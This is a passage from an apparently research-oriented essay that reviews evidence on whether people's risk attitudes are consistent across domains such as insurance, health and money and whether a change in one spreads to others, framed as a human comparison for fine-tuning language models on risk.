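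Einav and colleagues also calculated the range of risk aversion that would explain each choice, for 11,898 of the Alcoa employees, and checked whether each employee's six ranges overlapped. They were mainly interested in how employees ranked by risk aversion, so they added a multiplier for each domain that scaled all employees' expected losses up or down. The best-fitting multiplier for health insurance was 0.52, so employees chose as if they expected to pay about half of what they would actually pay on average.

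With these multipliers, one risk attitude could explain all six choices for about 30% of employees, compared with 5% to 8% without them (the article gives both figures). Allowing a multiplier for retirement saving alone raised the share to 28%, so the apparent level of risk aversion differed most for retirement saving.

Even the 30% needs some care, because a person who always picks the safest option fits the model automatically. A high enough risk aversion explains all her choices. Only about 5% of employees picked the safest option in all six domains, but 26% did so in the five insurance domains, where the model could explain the choices of at most 38%. So about two thirds of the apparently consistent insurance buyers had bought the most cover of every kind. Some of them may be very risk-averse, but others may just pick the top option every time.

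### People who already take one kind of risk

Another approach is to start with people known to take a particular risk. In *Domain Specificity in Experimental Measures and Participant Recruitment*, Hanoch, Johnson and Wilke (2006) recruited groups chosen for their relevance to particular domains, including extreme-sports enthusiasts and smokers. Most studies of risk-taking instead use whichever students are available, few of whom do anything very dangerous.

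According to *Decision-making competence predicts domain-specific risk attitudes* (Weller, Ceschi and Randolph, 2015), extreme-sports enthusiasts were more willing than other people to take recreational risks but no different in other domains. *HEXACO Personality Traits and Risky Choices in Hypothetical Financial Lotteries* describes a similar result for smokers, who were more likely than non-smokers to take health risks but not other kinds of risk.

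These results support a domain-specific account, but they don't rule out a modest general tendency. Suppose the extreme-sports enthusiasts were one standard deviation bolder about recreation than the comparison group. Among US adults, recreational and financial risk-taking on DOSPERT correlate at 0.41, so we would expect the enthusiasts to be only about 0.4 standard deviations bolder about money. A researcher needs roughly 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, so a study with smaller groups could easily miss it.

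Attitudes to risk in one domain sometimes predict real behaviour in another. Weller and colleagues cite research in which people with more favourable attitudes to gambling risks were more likely to trade stocks excessively, even though gambling and investing correlate only weakly on DOSPERT.

### Why laboratory gambles are a poor guide

Different laboratory gambling tasks identify different people as the biggest risk-takers, even though the experimenter controls the odds and participants win or lose real money. *The risk elicitation puzzle* (Pedroni, Frey and colleagues, 2017) compared six of these tasks in 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 from Basel and Berlin. The same people provided the 39 measures behind the general factor.

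In three of the tasks, participants chose between lotteries, and a fourth used grids of black and white dots to show the chances of winning. In the balloon task, participants earned a point for each pump but lost the points for that balloon if it burst. In the card task, they turned over cards for points until they chose to stop or hit a losing card. None of the tasks mentioned health, sport or any other setting, so any disagreement between their results arose within a single domain.

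The correlations between people's rankings on the six tasks ran from 0.06 to 0.34, averaging about 0.16. Levels of risk-taking differed even more between tasks. Compared with someone who maximises expected value, every participant was risk-averse in the balloon task, while 79% were risk-seeking in the card task. Only 13% of participants were on the same side of risk neutrality in all six tasks, compared with about 9% when the researchers randomly shuffled people's results within each task.

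Pedroni and colleagues then asked whether participants had stable preferences that the tasks expressed in different ways. They fitted *cumulative prospect theory*, a model in which people can give losses more weight than gains and treat some probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. In two of the lottery tasks, the typical participant gave losses 1.4 or 1.6 times as much weight as gains. In the card task, the typical participant gave losses only 0.43 times as much weight as gains. People's rankings on these quantities were even less consistent across tasks than their choices, with correlations of no more than about 0.12.

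The researchers also compared three models of how participants decided: prospect theory, expected utility theory and random choice. For only 17% of people, the same model fitted best in all three tasks the researchers modelled. They concluded that people probably construct their preferences while doing a task, using strategies that suit its design. This would help to explain why gambles predict other behaviour poorly, since a strategy that someone uses only for card games is little help in predicting how she will choose a pension.

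The size of the stakes probably matters too. The Swiss participants began with a bonus of 15 francs and the Germans with €10, which they could at most double or lose. At Alcoa, the riskiest health plan saved an employee about $1,000 a year in premiums compared with the safest. Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018) compared households' deductibles on three kinds of property insurance with the limits they chose on two kinds of liability insurance. They found evidence that households' ranking by risk-taking stayed the same between decisions with stakes of similar size, but not between decisions with very different stakes. If the same is true of smaller sums, a €10 gamble would be a poor guide to decisions about thousands of euros, even if people took the gamble seriously.

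People in laboratory gambles are also usually told the odds, which rarely happens in ordinary life. An employee choosing disability insurance has to guess how likely she is to be injured, so two employees with the same risk attitude may choose differently because their guesses differ.

### How much of the inconsistency is noise

All these correlations could be low even if people's risk attitudes were quite consistent, because every measure contains some noise. A participant may misread a lottery, click the wrong button or be unsure which option she prefers.

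Suppose that a person's score is her true score plus noise, and that the noise in one measure is unrelated to the noise in the other. The noise spreads people's scores further apart on both measures but does nothing to make the two sets of scores rise and fall together, so the correlation shrinks. A measure's *reliability* is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from true differences between people. The correction that raised DOSPERT's money–health figure earlier is called the *correction for attenuation*, and its general form is:

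r_true = r_observed / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

For example, if two measures with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 have an observed correlation of 0.20, the estimated true correlation is 0.20 / √0.30, or about 0.37. The correction raises the estimate of their shared variation from 4% to 13%.

The Caltech Cohort Study repeatedly surveys the university's students and rewards them according to their answers. When economists used its data to replicate three classic experiments, correcting for measurement error changed the results substantially. They also warned that noise can make researchers think they have discovered something new. Suppose that men enter more contests than women only because they are more willing to take risks. A researcher who controls for risk attitude with a noisy measure will remove only part of the difference, and may attribute the rest to a separate taste for competition.

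However, Pedroni and colleagues corrected for several kinds of measurement error and found that the overall pattern of results hardly changed. They also found that participants' poor numeracy did not contribute significantly to the disagreement between tasks. So noise clearly weakens these correlations, but it's unlikely to be the only reason they are low.

The size of the correction depends on the reliabilities, which are hard to estimate. A common method is to give people the same test twice and use the correlation between the two sets of scores as the reliability. With the students' retest figures of 0.44 for money and 0.80 for recreation, the correlation between those two DOSPERT domains would rise from 0.44 to 0.44 / √(0.44 × 0.80), or 0.74. This method treats every change over the month as noise, so 0.74 is too high if some students really did become bolder or more cautious about money.

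A correction based on Cronbach's alpha is usually smaller. Among 804 Italian adults who took the 40-item DOSPERT, Weller and colleagues found alphas from 0.68 for social risk-taking to 0.86 for ethical risk-taking. But alpha doesn't capture noise that affects all of a person's answers on the same day, such as a bad mood, so the correction may be too small.

Retest figures for real decisions are even harder to interpret. Alcoa employees' health insurance choices for 2003 and 2004 correlated at only 0.20, but the company had changed the plans in between. For 2004 and 2005, when the plans stayed the same, the correlation was between 0.85 and 0.90. Einav and colleagues think the second correlation is high mostly because people tend to keep the plan they have.

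Neither figure works well as a reliability. The method that gave the 0.20 also gave an average correlation of 0.26 between types of insurance, and dividing 0.26 by 0.20 gives a true correlation of 1.3, which is impossible. Using 0.85 to 0.90 instead raises the correlation only to about 0.30. That is probably too low, because an employee who chose the wrong plan in 2004 and never looked at it again would count as perfectly reliable. A reliability of 0.5 would give 0.52, but there is no firm basis for choosing 0.5.

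### A range for human consistency

The evidence does not support a single figure for how well people keep their order from one domain to another. These are the correlations before any correction for noise:

| What the researchers compared | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance with retirement saving (Einav and colleagues) | 0.03 to 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Six laboratory tasks, all about money (Pedroni and colleagues) | 0.06 to 0.34 | 0.16 |
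| Five types of insurance (Einav and colleagues) | 0.17 to 0.59 | 0.27 |
| Five DOSPERT domains, US adults | 0.21 to 0.63 | 0.36 |

A reasonable range for the correlation between an average pair of domains is about 0.2 to 0.5. The low end comes from uncorrected correlations between real choices, which average 0.19 in the Alcoa data when we include retirement saving. The high end comes from questionnaires corrected for noise. The DOSPERT average rises from 0.36 to 0.51 if each domain has a reliability of 0.7, and to 0.45 if the reliability is 0.8. The range excludes laboratory tasks, whose uncorrected correlations are even lower, because they measure agreement between methods within one domain. Still, they show that a low correlation between two domains may be partly due to a change of method.

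Questionnaires may give higher figures partly because they are less noisy than single decisions and partly because people answer all the items in the same style. Answering in the same style would make even the uncorrected figure too high, and the correction would raise it further.

Individual pairs of domains can fall well outside the range, so it's better to use a pair's own figure where one exists. For money and health, the best estimate from DOSPERT is 0.30 before correction and 0.44 after. The Alcoa data cannot confirm this estimate, because an employee who chooses a high deductible on her health insurance is risking her money, not her health.

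## Why people's risk-taking differs by domain, and whether that is inconsistent

Someone who skydives but keeps all her savings in a bank account may like risk in one part of her life and dislike it in another. Or she may dislike risk equally in both and think skydiving is safer than the stock market. The psychologists who developed DOSPERT favour the second explanation. If they are right, people's risk-taking differs by domain much more than their risk attitude does.

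### The risk–return model

Weber and colleagues adapted an equation from finance, where the usual assumption is that investors weigh an asset's expected return against its risk:

risk-taking = (a × expected benefit) + (b × perceived risk) + c

The number a is how strongly expected benefits attract a person, b is her attitude to perceived risk, and c is a constant. Someone with a negative b avoids activities that seem risky to her, and someone with a positive b seeks them out. In finance, an asset's risk is usually the variance of its returns, which is the same whoever is judging it, but the psychological version uses each person's own judgement of the risk.

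Suppose Eva has a = 0.8, b = −0.6 and c = 3. She rates two DOSPERT activities from 1 to 7 for benefit and risk, and the equation gives the likelihood that she would do each.

| Activity | Expected benefit | Perceived risk | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a skydiving class | 5 | 3 | (0.8 × 5) − (0.6 × 3) + 3 = 5.2 |
| Investing 5% of her income in a very speculative stock | 5 | 6 | (0.8 × 5) − (0.6 × 6) + 3 = 3.4 |

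Eva has the same attitude to perceived risk in both domains, even though she looks bold about recreation and cautious about money. Suppose Frank has the same a and c as Eva but rates both activities 6 for risk, and his b is −0.6 for money and −0.3 for recreation. His likelihoods are also 5.2 for recreation and 3.4 for money, so a researcher who saw only the likelihoods could not tell that Frank's attitude to perceived risk differs between the domains while Eva's does not.

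One version of the *Scoring Instructions for the DOSPERT Scale* explains how to estimate a and b for each respondent by fitting the equation to her ratings. This is feasible with all 30 items. But to test whether her b is the same in every domain, a researcher would have to fit the equation to each domain separately, and estimating three numbers from six items would give very noisy results.

### Whether the attitude to perceived risk is stable

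In the best-known early test, reported in *Perceived Risk Attitudes*, Weber and Milliman (1997) interviewed 54 people at the University of Chicago who had commuted there by train. The participants imagined that their current journey took 60 minutes and chose between pairs of alternative trains. For example, one train had a 30% chance of saving 40 minutes and otherwise saved nothing, while the other was equally likely to save 10 or 15 minutes. In half the pairs the trains were no slower than the current journey, and in the other half they were no faster. The participants also said which train in each pair was riskier, without being given a definition of risk.

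When the trains were faster, people chose the one with the more variable arrival time in 61% of cases, but when the trains were slower, they chose the less variable one in 62% of cases. By the usual definition, many of them switched from risk-seeking to risk-averse. But which train they considered riskier also changed. Among slower trains, they judged the more variable one riskier 85% of the time. Among faster trains, they judged the less variable one riskier 34% of the time, apparently because it ruled out a very large time saving.

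Weber and Milliman classified each person's risk attitude in three ways and checked whether it was the same for faster and slower trains. The last column shows how many matches we would expect by chance, given the totals in their article.

| Definition of risk attitude | Same attitude for both | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the person's utility curve for time | 22% | 26% |
| Shape of that curve after allowing for how much each minute matters to the person | 37% | 30% |
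| Preference for trains she judges more or less risky | 76% | 35% |

So people's utility curves for faster trains said nothing about their curves for slower ones, while their attitudes to perceived risk were quite stable.

In a second experiment, 24 graduate students, nearly all in business, invested an imaginary $100,000 in a simulated stock market. The researchers rigged one session so that most of the stocks a student chose went up, and another so that most went down. The students chose different stocks in the two sessions and changed their minds about which were risky. Yet 19 of the 24 had the same attitude to perceived risk in both sessions, compared with about 9 expected by chance. Under a looser definition, 20 did, compared with about 14 expected by chance. Mellers, Schwartz and Weber (1997), in *Do risk attitudes reflect in the eye of the beholder?*, found a similar result with gambles.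 The most common pattern of choices was to avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses, but the most common attitude to perceived risk was aversion for both gains and losses.

These results could be circular. If people call a train risky because they dislike it, they will seem averse to perceived risk in every situation. However, 12 of the 54 commuters preferred the trains they judged riskier both when the trains were faster and when they were slower, which circularity can't explain. A bigger limitation is that each experiment compared situations within a single domain. A stable attitude to risk across early and late trains doesn't show that someone has the same attitude to risk when skydiving and when buying shares.

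Blais and Weber compared domains using the perceived-risk ratings from their 359 DOSPERT respondents. On average, each extra point of perceived risk went with 0.87 fewer points of risk-taking. They estimated that this drop was between 0.12 and 1.62 points for about 95% of people, so nearly everyone disliked perceived risk to some degree. Differences in perceived risk accounted for 59% of the variation in a person's risk-taking from one domain to another.

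The 59% is weaker evidence than it appears. The analysis gave each person one slope for all five domains, so it assumed that b was constant rather than testing this. Social risks probably also account for much of the result, because they stand out on both measures. They average only 17.0 for perceived risk, while the other four domains average between 26.5 and 28.2. Although those four are close in perceived risk, people are clearly more willing to take recreational risks than ethical ones. They are also more willing to take health and safety risks than financial or ethical ones, even though health and safety scores highest for perceived risk. Average perceived risk therefore explains why people are more willing to take social risks, but not these differences among the other four domains.

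Blais and Weber also analysed each domain separately, comparing people who saw more risk in it with people who saw less. Among French speakers, each additional point of perceived risk went with 1.17 fewer points of recreational risk-taking but only 0.49 fewer points of social risk-taking. Among English speakers, the decrease ranged from 0.54 points for recreation to 0.09 for ethics. These slopes compare different people, so they are not individual b values. Expected benefits, which Blais and Weber did not ask about, could also distort the slopes. Still, we would expect the slopes to be more alike if people had much the same b in every domain. Most people probably dislike perceived risk in every domain, but more in some domains than in others.

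### Where differences in perception come from

Blais and Weber cite earlier research by Slovic and others showing that risks seem greater when they are unfamiliar, uncontrollable or dreadful. Domains differ in all three respects. Eva's rating of 3 for skydiving is unsurprising if she has already jumped several times and packs her own parachute. She has no such control over a share price. According to Weber and colleagues, managers make a similar distinction between gambling, where they can't influence the odds, and business risks, which they think they can manage with skill. Weber and colleagues also cite a study which found that entrepreneurs didn't like risk more than other managers did, but were too optimistic about their chances.

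Learning could produce domain differences even without any judgement of risk. In simulations from *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*, agents repeatedly chose between a more and a less variable option in four tasks. Caution was the better strategy in some tasks and boldness in others. Each agent inherited two learning rates, which determined how much it adjusted its expectations after good and bad surprises. Over many generations, populations that faced at least one task where boldness was better generally evolved to learn more from good surprises than from bad ones. These agents could learn to be cautious in one task and bold in another within a single lifetime.

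On this account, the general part of risk-taking is an inherited way of learning, and the domain-specific part is what each individual has learned. The account fits the questionnaire evidence reasonably well, but the simulated tasks did not represent money, health or any other real domain.

### What expected utility allows

None of this settles whether it is coherent to have different risk attitudes in different domains. Suppose Eva cares about money and years of healthy life, and her utility is

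U = √dollars + years

where both terms count only what a gamble adds to what she already has. A coin flip for $100 or nothing has an expected utility of 0.5 × √100 = 5. A sure $25 gives her the same utility, so her certainty equivalent is $25, only half the flip's expected value. A coin flip for ten extra years or none also has an expected utility of 5, and its certainty equivalent is five years, exactly its expected value. Eva is therefore risk-averse about money and risk-neutral about years of life. But all her choices maximise the same function, so they are fully consistent.

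The formula also makes $100 worth ten years of life, which is absurd. Multiplying the years by 10,000 makes $100 worth about nine hours and leaves both of her risk attitudes unchanged. How much she values money relative to years of life is therefore separate from her willingness to gamble with either.

Multi-attribute utility theory deals with functions like this, which combine several goods. Analysts often work out a separate curve for each good before combining the curves. Dyer and Sarin (1981) note in *Relative Risk Aversion* that the curves sometimes show that the same person is risk-seeking about one good and risk-averse about another.

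### The case for a single underlying attitude

Dyer and Sarin (1982) thought that such differences might be superficial. They imagine someone who is indifferent between three oranges for sure and a coin flip for eight oranges or none. The flip yields four oranges on average, so the standard definition makes her risk-averse. But going from no oranges to three may matter to her exactly as much as going from three to eight. The flip then gives her an even chance of two equal steps up or none, which averages one step, the same as three oranges for sure. Her indifference would show only that she cares less about each extra orange, not that she is averse to risk itself.

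To separate the two, Dyer and Sarin use a second curve, v, which records how strongly someone prefers one sure outcome to another. They write her utility as a function of it:

u(x) = f(v(x))

If f is a straight line, she is *relatively risk-neutral*, because she doesn't mind risk once we allow for her strength of preference. If f is concave, she is relatively risk-averse. For example, if three oranges were still the halfway point in value but she would accept two oranges in place of the flip, she would be giving up one orange purely to avoid the risk.

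Eva's caution about money could come from how she values money or from a dislike of risk itself. If her first $25 matters to her as much as the next $75, that explains her caution, and she is neutral toward risk itself. If every dollar matters to her equally, she dislikes the risk itself. She would make the same choices between money gambles in both cases.

The distinction matters when someone's risk attitude changes. Suppose Eva starts out relatively risk-neutral and later becomes risk-neutral about money in the ordinary sense, so she values the $100 flip at $50. At least two changes could explain this.

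| | Utility | Certainty equivalent, $100 flip | Certainty equivalent, ten-year flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva at first | √dollars + years | $25 | 5 years |
| She now values money differently | dollars + years | $50 | 5 years |
| Her underlying attitude to risk has changed | (√dollars + years)² | $50 | 7.1 years |

The second and third versions of Eva choose identically between all money gambles, because the square of √dollars is dollars. But only the third has become more willing to gamble with years of life. Both are coherent, so coherence neither requires a change in risk attitude to spread from money to other goods nor forbids it. The same is true for a language model trained on lotteries. Questions without any risk would help to tell the two versions apart, because the third Eva still thinks $100 is worth ten years, whereas the second thinks $10 is.

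Dyer and Sarin conjectured that a person has the same relative risk attitude towards every good, at least within one role. They expected that a manager might treat the company's money differently from her own. According to Dillenberger and Lu, Alaoui and Penta (2025) also split utility into an attitude to risk and a value for sure outcomes, and in their approach the attitude to risk carries over between domains.

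The evidence is poor for the conjecture that a person's relative risk attitude, meaning their risk attitude after accounting for strength of preference, is the same across domains. Keller (1985) compared utility and strength of preference in 29 cases and found that the same person's relative risk attitude differed from one good to another. In Weber and Milliman's commuter study, relative risk attitudes matched for only 37% of people, not much better than chance. *The Relationship Between Risk Attitude and Strength of Preference*, a study of 253 farmers over two years, supports the idea that risk attitude and strength of preference are distinct, but it doesn't show that people have a single relative risk attitude.

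These failures are not conclusive, because strength of preference is hard to measure. Weber and Milliman asked commuters how much they would pay for a faster train. Dyer and Sarin had warned that this method introduces a second good, money, and works only if the value of saving time doesn't depend on how much money the person has. The alternative is to ask people directly how strongly they feel, but researchers can't check those answers against people's choices.

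### Different attitudes to equally good prizes

Dillenberger and Lu compare attitudes to risk without measuring strength of preference. They look for prizes of two kinds that a person finds equally good when they are certain, then check whether she also finds gambles over those prizes equally good. If she doesn't, her attitude to risk itself must differ between the two kinds of prize. They call this attitude *pure* risk aversion.

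In one example, a traveller thinks a holiday in Rome is as good as $3,000, one in New York as good as $2,950 and one in Barcelona as good as $2,800. He is risk-neutral about money, so he values a coin flip between $3,000 and $2,800 at $2,900. Yet he prefers a coin flip between Rome and Barcelona to a certain trip to New York. He says he is more tolerant of risk with cities than with money.

This preference violates expected utility theory. Since Rome and $3,000 have the same utility, swapping one for the other in any gamble makes it neither better nor worse. The same is true of Barcelona and $2,800. The flip between the cities must therefore be exactly as good as the flip between the sums of money, and he values that flip at $50 less than New York.

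Eva passes the same test. She thinks $100 is as good as ten years, and she values the $100 flip and the ten-year flip equally because both have a utility of 5. She has two risk attitudes by the standard definition but only one by Dillenberger and Lu's. Expected utility theory allows risk attitudes to differ across domains under the standard definition but not under theirs, so much of the argument over whether coherence requires a uniform attitude depends on which definition people use.

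Dillenberger and Lu then relax the theory just enough to allow for the traveller. In their model, a person first works out how good the gamble is within each domain, using a curve φ for that domain, and then averages the results according to each domain's probability:

V = Σ (probability of domain i) × φᵢ⁻¹(average of φᵢ(u) within domain i)

In this example, the utility of $2,800 is 0, that of $2,950 is 0.75 and that of $3,000 is 1. For money, φ is a straight line, so the flip between $3,000 and $2,800 has a value of 0.5. For cities, φ(u) = u⁴. The average of 0⁴ and 1⁴ is 0.5, and its fourth root is about 0.84, so the flip between Rome and Barcelona has a higher value than New York, which is at 0.75. The flip is worth about $2,968 to him.

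Real people seem to make choices like this. Dillenberger and Lu cite a 2024 experiment by DeJarnette in which people were considerably more risk-averse when allocating Amazon credit than when allocating goods of the same monetary value. They also mention companies that sell surprise trips, whose customers learn their destination only shortly before they leave.

It is harder to say whether the traveller is being irrational. Suppose he already has the trip to New York and would pay a small fee to exchange it for the coin flip between Rome and Barcelona. After the coin lands, he would be just as happy to take the cash value of whichever trip he had won. He would then have given up something worth $2,950 for an average of $2,900, less the fee, which he would have refused to do if offered the same gamble for cash at the outset. But he may enjoy the suspense, in which case a surprise trip to Rome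 is a different and better outcome than one he booked himself, and expected utility theory can accommodate his choice.

In the model, a person's choices also determine what counts as a domain. The same traveller treats gambles over mountain holidays just like gambles over money, so for him holidays as a whole are not a domain. Dillenberger and Lu suggest using domains defined this way to decide when a measure of risk aversion from one context, such as health insurance, can predict choices in another, such as investment. If the person's choices put the outcomes of both contexts in the same domain, the measure can predict choices in both. Otherwise, researchers have to measure risk aversion again in the new context.

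### Choosing for someone else

People also have reasons to take different risks depending on who bears them. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (Thoma, 2022) starts from the view, held by a growing number of decision theorists, that rational people can differ in how much risk they accept even if they value the outcomes identically. This raises the question of which attitude to use when choosing for another person. We might be free to use any reasonable attitude, required to use a particular one, or required to adopt the other person's.

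One proposal for making risky decisions on someone else's behalf is to follow that person's attitude to risk if we know it and to be cautious if we don't. Suppose a doctor would never have risky knee surgery herself. If a patient is happy to take the risk, she should recommend the operation. If another patient arrives unconscious and nobody knows his attitude, she should choose the safer treatment. She would be following one rule in both cases, although her decisions would look erratic to anyone who saw only the treatments.

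The cautious default is controversial. Some philosophers have used it to argue that preventing human extinction is less valuable than it seems, because humanity's survival is a gamble on behalf of future people. Mogensen denies that respecting other people's risk attitudes requires caution on behalf of future generations. Part of Mogensen's objection concerns how to combine the interests of many different people. Buchak (2026) argues that taking a risk for one person is much like distributing benefits and burdens among several.

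A similar problem arises for machines. Thoma notes in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that self-driving cars and nursing robots make decisions that could seriously harm people, although the machines are not morally responsible. A system that serves thousands of people can't adopt all their attitudes to risk at once unless it treats each person differently.

In practice, people are slightly more cautious for others than for themselves. Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021) quotes a review by Pavel Atanasov of 18 studies with 4,784 participants, which found an average difference of 0.15 standard deviations. The difference rose to 0.33 when losses were possible and was not significant when people could only gain. People may just fear being blamed for a loss, so this doesn't show that they follow the cautious rule.

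### Where people are inconsistent

The clearest inconsistency is making opposite choices when only the description has changed. Suppose someone gives Eva $100, and she must either lose $50 for certain or flip a coin to decide whether she loses all $100 or nothing. On another day she starts with nothing, and must either gain $50 for certain or flip a coin to decide whether she gains $100 or nothing. On both days she is choosing between ending up with $50 and an even chance of $100 or nothing. Prospect theory describes people as averse to risk with gains and drawn to it with losses, which suggests that many people would gamble on the first day and take the sure $50 on the second. If Eva cares only about how much money she ends up with, no utility curve can justify both choices.

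The commuters who switched between faster and slower trains were not inconsistent in this way. A 40-minute journey and an 80-minute journey are different outcomes, and a utility curve may bend in opposite directions for early and late arrivals.

A stable attitude to perceived risk would not make Eva consistent either. Weber and colleagues report that most people who switch between gains and losses see the gamble as riskier when they might gain, but the sure loss as riskier when they might lose. If Eva is one of them, she picks the option that seems less risky on both days, so b, her attitude to perceived risk, stays the same. Her perception is inconsistent because it changes with the wording, although the outcomes and their probabilities do not. She could reply that losing $50 is a worse experience than failing to gain it. A reasonable test is whether she would still want to choose differently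 after seeing both descriptions side by side.

It is less clear whether people are consistent when they treat different kinds of insurance differently. $250 off a car repair and $250 off a house repair are the same good, so the households that seemed more risk-averse about their homes than their cars cannot appeal to different utility curves for different goods, as Eva can for money and years of life. They would need some other reason, such as overestimating the risk of burglary or needing cash more after a storm. Alcoa employees who bought the most insurance but put their retirement savings in shares have a somewhat better justification, because they won't need those savings for years.

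## When one human risk attitude changes, whether the others follow

Most of the evidence so far compares different people at one point in time. Fine-tuning changes one model, so the closer human comparison is a person whose attitude to one kind of risk changes. If a woman becomes more willing to risk her money at 45, does she also become more willing to risk her health?

Comparing different people and following the same people over time can lead to different conclusions. Correlations across people partly reflect lasting differences such as sex and upbringing, which can't directly explain why one person's answers change between 35 and 45. Two domains could also be almost unrelated across people and still change together, for example if some people became more cautious about both after having children.

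Following people over time doesn't establish whether a change in one risk attitude causes a change in another. An illness might make someone more cautious about both money and health, without either attitude affecting the other. In fine-tuning, the experimenter can train a model on financial risk alone and measure which other risk attitudes change.

### Ten years of answers from the same people

The best long-run data come from Germany's household panel, which asked adults in 2004, 2009 and 2014 to rate their willingness to take risks in six domains from 0 to 10. *Stability and Change in Risk-Taking Propensity Across the Adult Life Span* (Josef, Richter and colleagues, 2016) covers 11,903 adults who answered at least twice.

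The researchers used a *growth curve model*, which describes each person's answers in a domain with a straight line:

answer = starting level + (slope × time) + noise

A man who rates his willingness to take financial risks at 5, then 4, then 3 has a slope of −2 points per decade. If he instead answers 5, 3 and 5, his slope is zero and the model treats the dip as noise. The model then estimates how closely people's slopes in one domain correlate with their slopes in another.

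| | Driving | Financial | Recreational | Occupational | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 0.65 | | | | |
| Recreational | 0.66 | 0.64 | | | |
| Occupational | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.72 | | |
| Health | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.64 | |
| Social | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.55 |

The average correlation is 0.58, so people who became bolder in one domain usually became bolder in the others too. The correlation between changes in the money and health domains is 0.56. Changes varied about as much in one of these domains as in the other, so if someone's financial answer rose one point more than average, their health answer would typically rise about 0.55 points more than average.

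Because the panel and DOSPERT ask different questions, it is fairer to compare these correlations with those between the panel's own answers at a single time than with the much lower 0.36 average between DOSPERT's domains. The panel's seven risk questions (the six domains and a general one) have a Cronbach's alpha of 0.85, which implies an average correlation of about 0.45 between pairs of questions. The growth curve model removes a lot of noise, so this figure needs a similar correction. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, estimate that questions about willingness to take risks have an average reliability of 0.61, and correcting for that raises 0.45 to a little over 0.7. Changes in people's risk attitudes therefore seem somewhat less closely correlated across domains than their levels are, though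 this is a rough calculation that combines figures from different samples.

Some of the 0.58 may also reflect how people answer questionnaires. The six questions appear together, so a respondent who gives higher answers in 2014 for any reason will seem to have become more willing to take risks in all six domains.

Josef and colleagues could not identify what caused the changes. Changes in income were essentially unrelated to changes in risk-taking, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.06. Changes in personality were more closely related. For example, people who became more open to new experiences also tended to become more willing to take risks in general (a correlation of 0.24).

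Changes in two risk attitudes can be correlated across people even when the averages move in opposite directions. Over the decade, the average respondent became bolder about driving and slightly more cautious about money, yet respondents' slopes for the two correlated at 0.65. People whose boldness about driving increased most tended to have the smallest increases in financial caution.

Ageing doesn't change all risk attitudes equally. Murray, Neyse and Schröder (2023), in *Changes in risk attitudes vary across domains throughout the life course*, used the same panel and tried to separate the effects of age from those of birth year and historical period. They found that risk-taking in finance, work and leisure falls considerably with age, while risk-taking in health and in trusting other people changes little. They also estimated that ten more years of age would reduce investment in stocks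 by 2.80% through the change in financial risk attitude, but by only 0.04% when they used the general risk question instead.

### Real change and noise

Standard economic models assume that a person's risk preferences don't change. Schildberg-Hörisch (2018), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable?*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that they are persistent and moderately stable, but not stable enough to fit that assumption. In the German panel, correlations between answers given ten years apart ranged from 0.38 for health to 0.50 for driving and recreation.

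Schildberg-Hörisch suggests thinking of a person's risk preference as a distribution. Its average can shift with age or after an economic crisis, and their preference also varies around that average with stress, emotion and self-control. A woman who turns down a gamble after a bad day at work may accept it the following week. Her attitudes to risk in two domains could move together from day to day because of her mood, even if a lasting change in one never spread to the other.

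Noise is a bigger problem for measuring change than for measuring levels, because subtracting one score from another removes much of what is stable about a person but keeps the noise in both scores. If a measure is equally reliable and equally spread out on both occasions, then

reliability of change = (reliability − retest correlation) / (1 − retest correlation)

With a reliability of 0.61 and the panel's ten-year retest correlation of 0.42 for money, the reliability of the change in people's financial answers is (0.61 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42), or 0.33. Only a third of the variation in how much those answers changed would be real. If the changes in two domains both had this reliability, a true correlation of 0.58 between them would appear as only 0.19 in the raw scores. A researcher who subtracted old answers from new ones could easily conclude that changes in the two domains were nearly unrelated.

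The problem is worse for gambling tasks. Bagaïni and colleagues, who pooled 358 measures from 579,114 people, estimate an average reliability of 0.25 for behavioural measures such as lotteries and the balloon task. With that reliability, if the retest correlation were 0.20, the reliability of change would be about 0.06. Researchers can still use a before-and-after lottery to detect an average shift in a large group, but they can learn almost nothing from it about which individuals changed.

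### Crashes and earthquakes

Shocks make it easier to identify a cause, because people don't choose to live through a depression or an earthquake. The best-known study, *Depression Babies* (Malmendier and Nagel, 2011), used American household surveys from 1960 to 2007 to compare people by the stock market returns they had lived through, measured as a weighted average for each household (*Depression Babies and Risk-Taking*, NBER, 2009). People who had lived through low returns reported less willingness to take financial risk and were less likely to own stocks, and those who did own stocks held a smaller share of their liquid assets in them.

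All these outcomes are financial, so the study can't show whether bad years in the market also make people wary of surgery or skydiving. Even within finance, the effects may be specific to the type of asset. People who had experienced low bond returns were less likely to own bonds, which looks more like a lesson about bonds than a new attitude to risk. Those who had experienced low stock returns were also more pessimistic about future returns, so they may have avoided stocks because they expected less from them, without any change in risk attitude.

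Hanaoka, Shigeoka and Watanabe (2018), in *Do Risk Preferences Change?*, used data on 3,221 people from just before and about a year after Japan's 2011 earthquake. In both surveys, respondents said how much they would pay for a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of winning ¥100,000 (about $1,000). Because the question stated the odds and the prize, any change in the answers is unlikely to come from a change in perceived risk.

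Before the earthquake, the average man's answers implied he would pay about ¥13,000 for the ticket, which had an expected value of ¥50,000. Men became more risk-tolerant where the shaking was strongest. The change in this implied price was about ¥3,000 higher in places with a seismic intensity of 6 than in places with an intensity of 4, where the ground accelerated about a tenth as much. The effect was almost as large five years later. The results for women were less robust and, if anything, in the opposite direction.

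Hanaoka and colleagues also found that among men in the hardest-hit places, gambling and drinking rose with the earthquake's intensity. Gambling is similar to the lottery question, so this is hardly transfer to a new domain. Drinking is more interesting because heavy drinking is one of DOSPERT's health items. But people may drink more after a disaster because they are distressed or their friends are drinking, and the researchers warn that such behaviour depends on more than risk preferences. Even if the men had become more tolerant of health risks, the earthquake could have changed that attitude directly, not through their attitude to financial risk.

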